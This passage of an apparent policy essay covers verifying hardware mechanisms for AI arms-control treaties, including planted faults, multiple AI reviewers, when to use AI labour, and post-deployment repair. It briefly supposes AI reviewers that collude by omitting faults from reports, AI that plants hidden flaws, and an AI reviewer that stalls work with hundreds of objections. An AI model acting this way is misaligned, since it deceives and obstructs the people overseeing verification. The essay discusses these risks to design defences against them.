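The result is more useful if the team reports each kind of fault separately. The 12 planted faults that the reviewers found might include 11 of the 12 coding mistakes but only 1 of the 8 cases where the design dropped a requirement. The overall rate of 60% would then hide that the reviewers are very good at finding coding mistakes and poor at finding dropped requirements. If 8 of the 9 real faults they found were coding mistakes and 1 was a dropped requirement, the better estimate would be that about one coding mistake and seven dropped requirements remain unfound.

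The team that plants faults should therefore include the kinds of weakness this sort of project is likely to have, such as a tolerance that is too generous or a check that passes when a server doesn't answer. Skilled people could earn a bonus for each fault they plant that the review misses. The builders, including any AI, shouldn't know which faults are planted. Before release, someone must confirm that the final version is not the copy with the planted faults.

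### Using several AI systems

A project can use AI systems from different developers, one to build the mechanism and others to review it. At a minimum, no model should judge its own work, since Epoch AI found that models preferred their own output to better human work.

Using several reviewers, like using several layers of verification, helps most when their misses are unrelated. If three systems each miss 40% of faults independently, all three would miss a given fault only 6.4% of the time.

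But systems from different developers share much of their training data, and some learn from one another's output, so they will probably miss many of the same faults. Suppose that a quarter of the faults are unrecognisable to all three systems, and that each system misses 20% of the rest. Each still misses 40% overall, but all three together now miss about 26%, four times as many as before. A fourth such system would lower this only to about 25%. A human specialist who found just 30% of the remaining faults would lower it to 18%, so adding a reviewer with different blind spots can help more than adding one with a higher score.

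Planted faults can show how much two systems' errors overlap. If each system misses 8 of 20 faults and their misses are unrelated, about 3 faults should escape both. If 7 escape both, the second system caught only one fault that the first missed, so it added very little.

Systems from rival developers might also share an interest in weak verification, like the AIs that design treaty hardware together in *AI 2027*. They wouldn't need to communicate to hide a fault, because each could leave it out of its report. Planted faults would expose this only if the systems couldn't tell them from real ones.

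An AI reviewer can also delay a project by raising hundreds of plausible objections. The project can require the reviewer to back each objection with a repeatable demonstration, such as an input that makes the program accept a forbidden job. A person has to judge the arguments for objections that no demonstration could settle, such as a complaint about the threat model.

### Whether to use AI labour at all

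Excluding AI from the project would make the work take longer, though it looks like the safest policy because people would understand more of the design and no AI could have planted a flaw in it. Few people are available to do the work. IFP says that, even by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people worldwide work on technical AI verification. Arms-control equipment also needs an early start. Harack and colleagues note that work on the verification equipment for the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty began years before it was signed.

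Excluding AI doesn't guarantee a strong mechanism either. People can make mistakes or have hostile aims, and people wrote the standard for Dual_EC_DRBG. A ban on AI would also be hard to enforce, since suppliers and individual engineers may use it without saying so.

Whether to use AI depends on how much more likely AI makes a hidden weakness, and how much harm that weakness would do. In the earlier example, a project took 48 months without AI and about 32 with it. If the mechanism matters for five years from the start of the project, it would be in use for 12 months of that period without AI and about 28 with it.

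Count each month with a sound mechanism as a gain of 1, and each month of relying on a faulty one as a loss of 3. If people working without AI leave a serious hidden weakness 5% of the time (an invented figure), excluding AI is worth:

12 × (0.95 − 0.05 × 3) = 9.6

If *p* is the chance of a serious hidden weakness when AI helps, using AI is worth:

28 × [(1 − *p*) − 3*p*] = 28 × (1 − 4*p*)

Using AI is the better choice when *p* is below about 16%. If relying on a faulty mechanism does 10 units of harm a month instead of 3, that threshold falls to about 7%. Nobody knows *p*, though planted faults and attacks by outsiders provide some evidence. Starting where a failure would do little harm makes it easier to justify using AI.

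The project can also use AI for some tasks and not others. The best tasks for AI are those where people can check the output cheaply:

| Task | Who should do it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Writing proofs | AI | A small program can check them, although people must approve the specification |
| Searching for faults | AI and people | Anyone can confirm a reported fault, but finding none proves little |
| Writing extra tests | AI, in addition to the testers' own | People can run them on versions with known faults |
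| Choosing the adversary and thresholds | People | Checking the choice takes about as much judgement as making it |
| Selecting units to open | People | Dice are enough, and a predictable choice would spoil the test |
| Holding the signing keys | People | A misused key could undo every other check |
| Accepting the mechanism | People | Someone has to answer for the decision |

This division keeps much of the time saving. In the 48-month project, AI could speed up 18 months of the work. If AI does 12 of those months ten times as fast and people do the other 6 at the usual pace, the project takes 1.2 + 6 + 30 = 37.2 months. That is about five months longer than using AI for all 18, but eleven months shorter than excluding it. For most projects this is probably the best choice, provided people check the AI's output. If they are so short of time that they approve it unread, the project takes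 on the same risk as using AI for all 18 months.

### Repair after deployment

Some faults will survive a good review, so the requirements should say how the owner will repair or replace the mechanism. Baker and colleagues point out that manufacturers can fix some firmware after a chip leaves the factory but usually can't fix the hardware. In many chips, the first code that runs at start-up is also permanent. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. At the same price, replacing the 20.2 million chips that Koopmanschap and Barten count would cost about $600 billion. A government is unlikely to pay that much to correct one flaw, so it would probably keep using the faulty chips and might be reluctant to admit the fault.

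A separate device that technicians can unplug is much cheaper to replace than a mechanism built into the AI chip. If the device cost 5% as much as the chip, replacing one for every chip would cost about $30 billion. This is a good reason to keep the mechanism outside the chip where possible, even if a built-in version would monitor more of the chip's activity.

Replacement also depends on spare parts and people who understand the equipment. The United States first used its radiation detectors for the INF Treaty and later for START and New START. Sandia Lab News reports that the team maintaining them eventually called retired suppliers to ask for spare parts. A simple published design helps because another factory can make the equipment if the first one closes.

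Every repair is an opportunity to alter the mechanism. Harack and colleagues suggest that inspectors re-examine hardware after the prover has maintained it. New units should go through random selection again, and a changed design needs a new review. The parties should also agree on what happens while the mechanism is out of service, such as inspectors visiting every week or the owner switching off the affected chips.

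Suppose six faults remain at acceptance and outsiders find a third of the remaining ones each year. If the owner can repair the mechanism, about two undiscovered faults will be left after three years. If nobody can repair it, all six will still be there, and about four of them will be publicly known.
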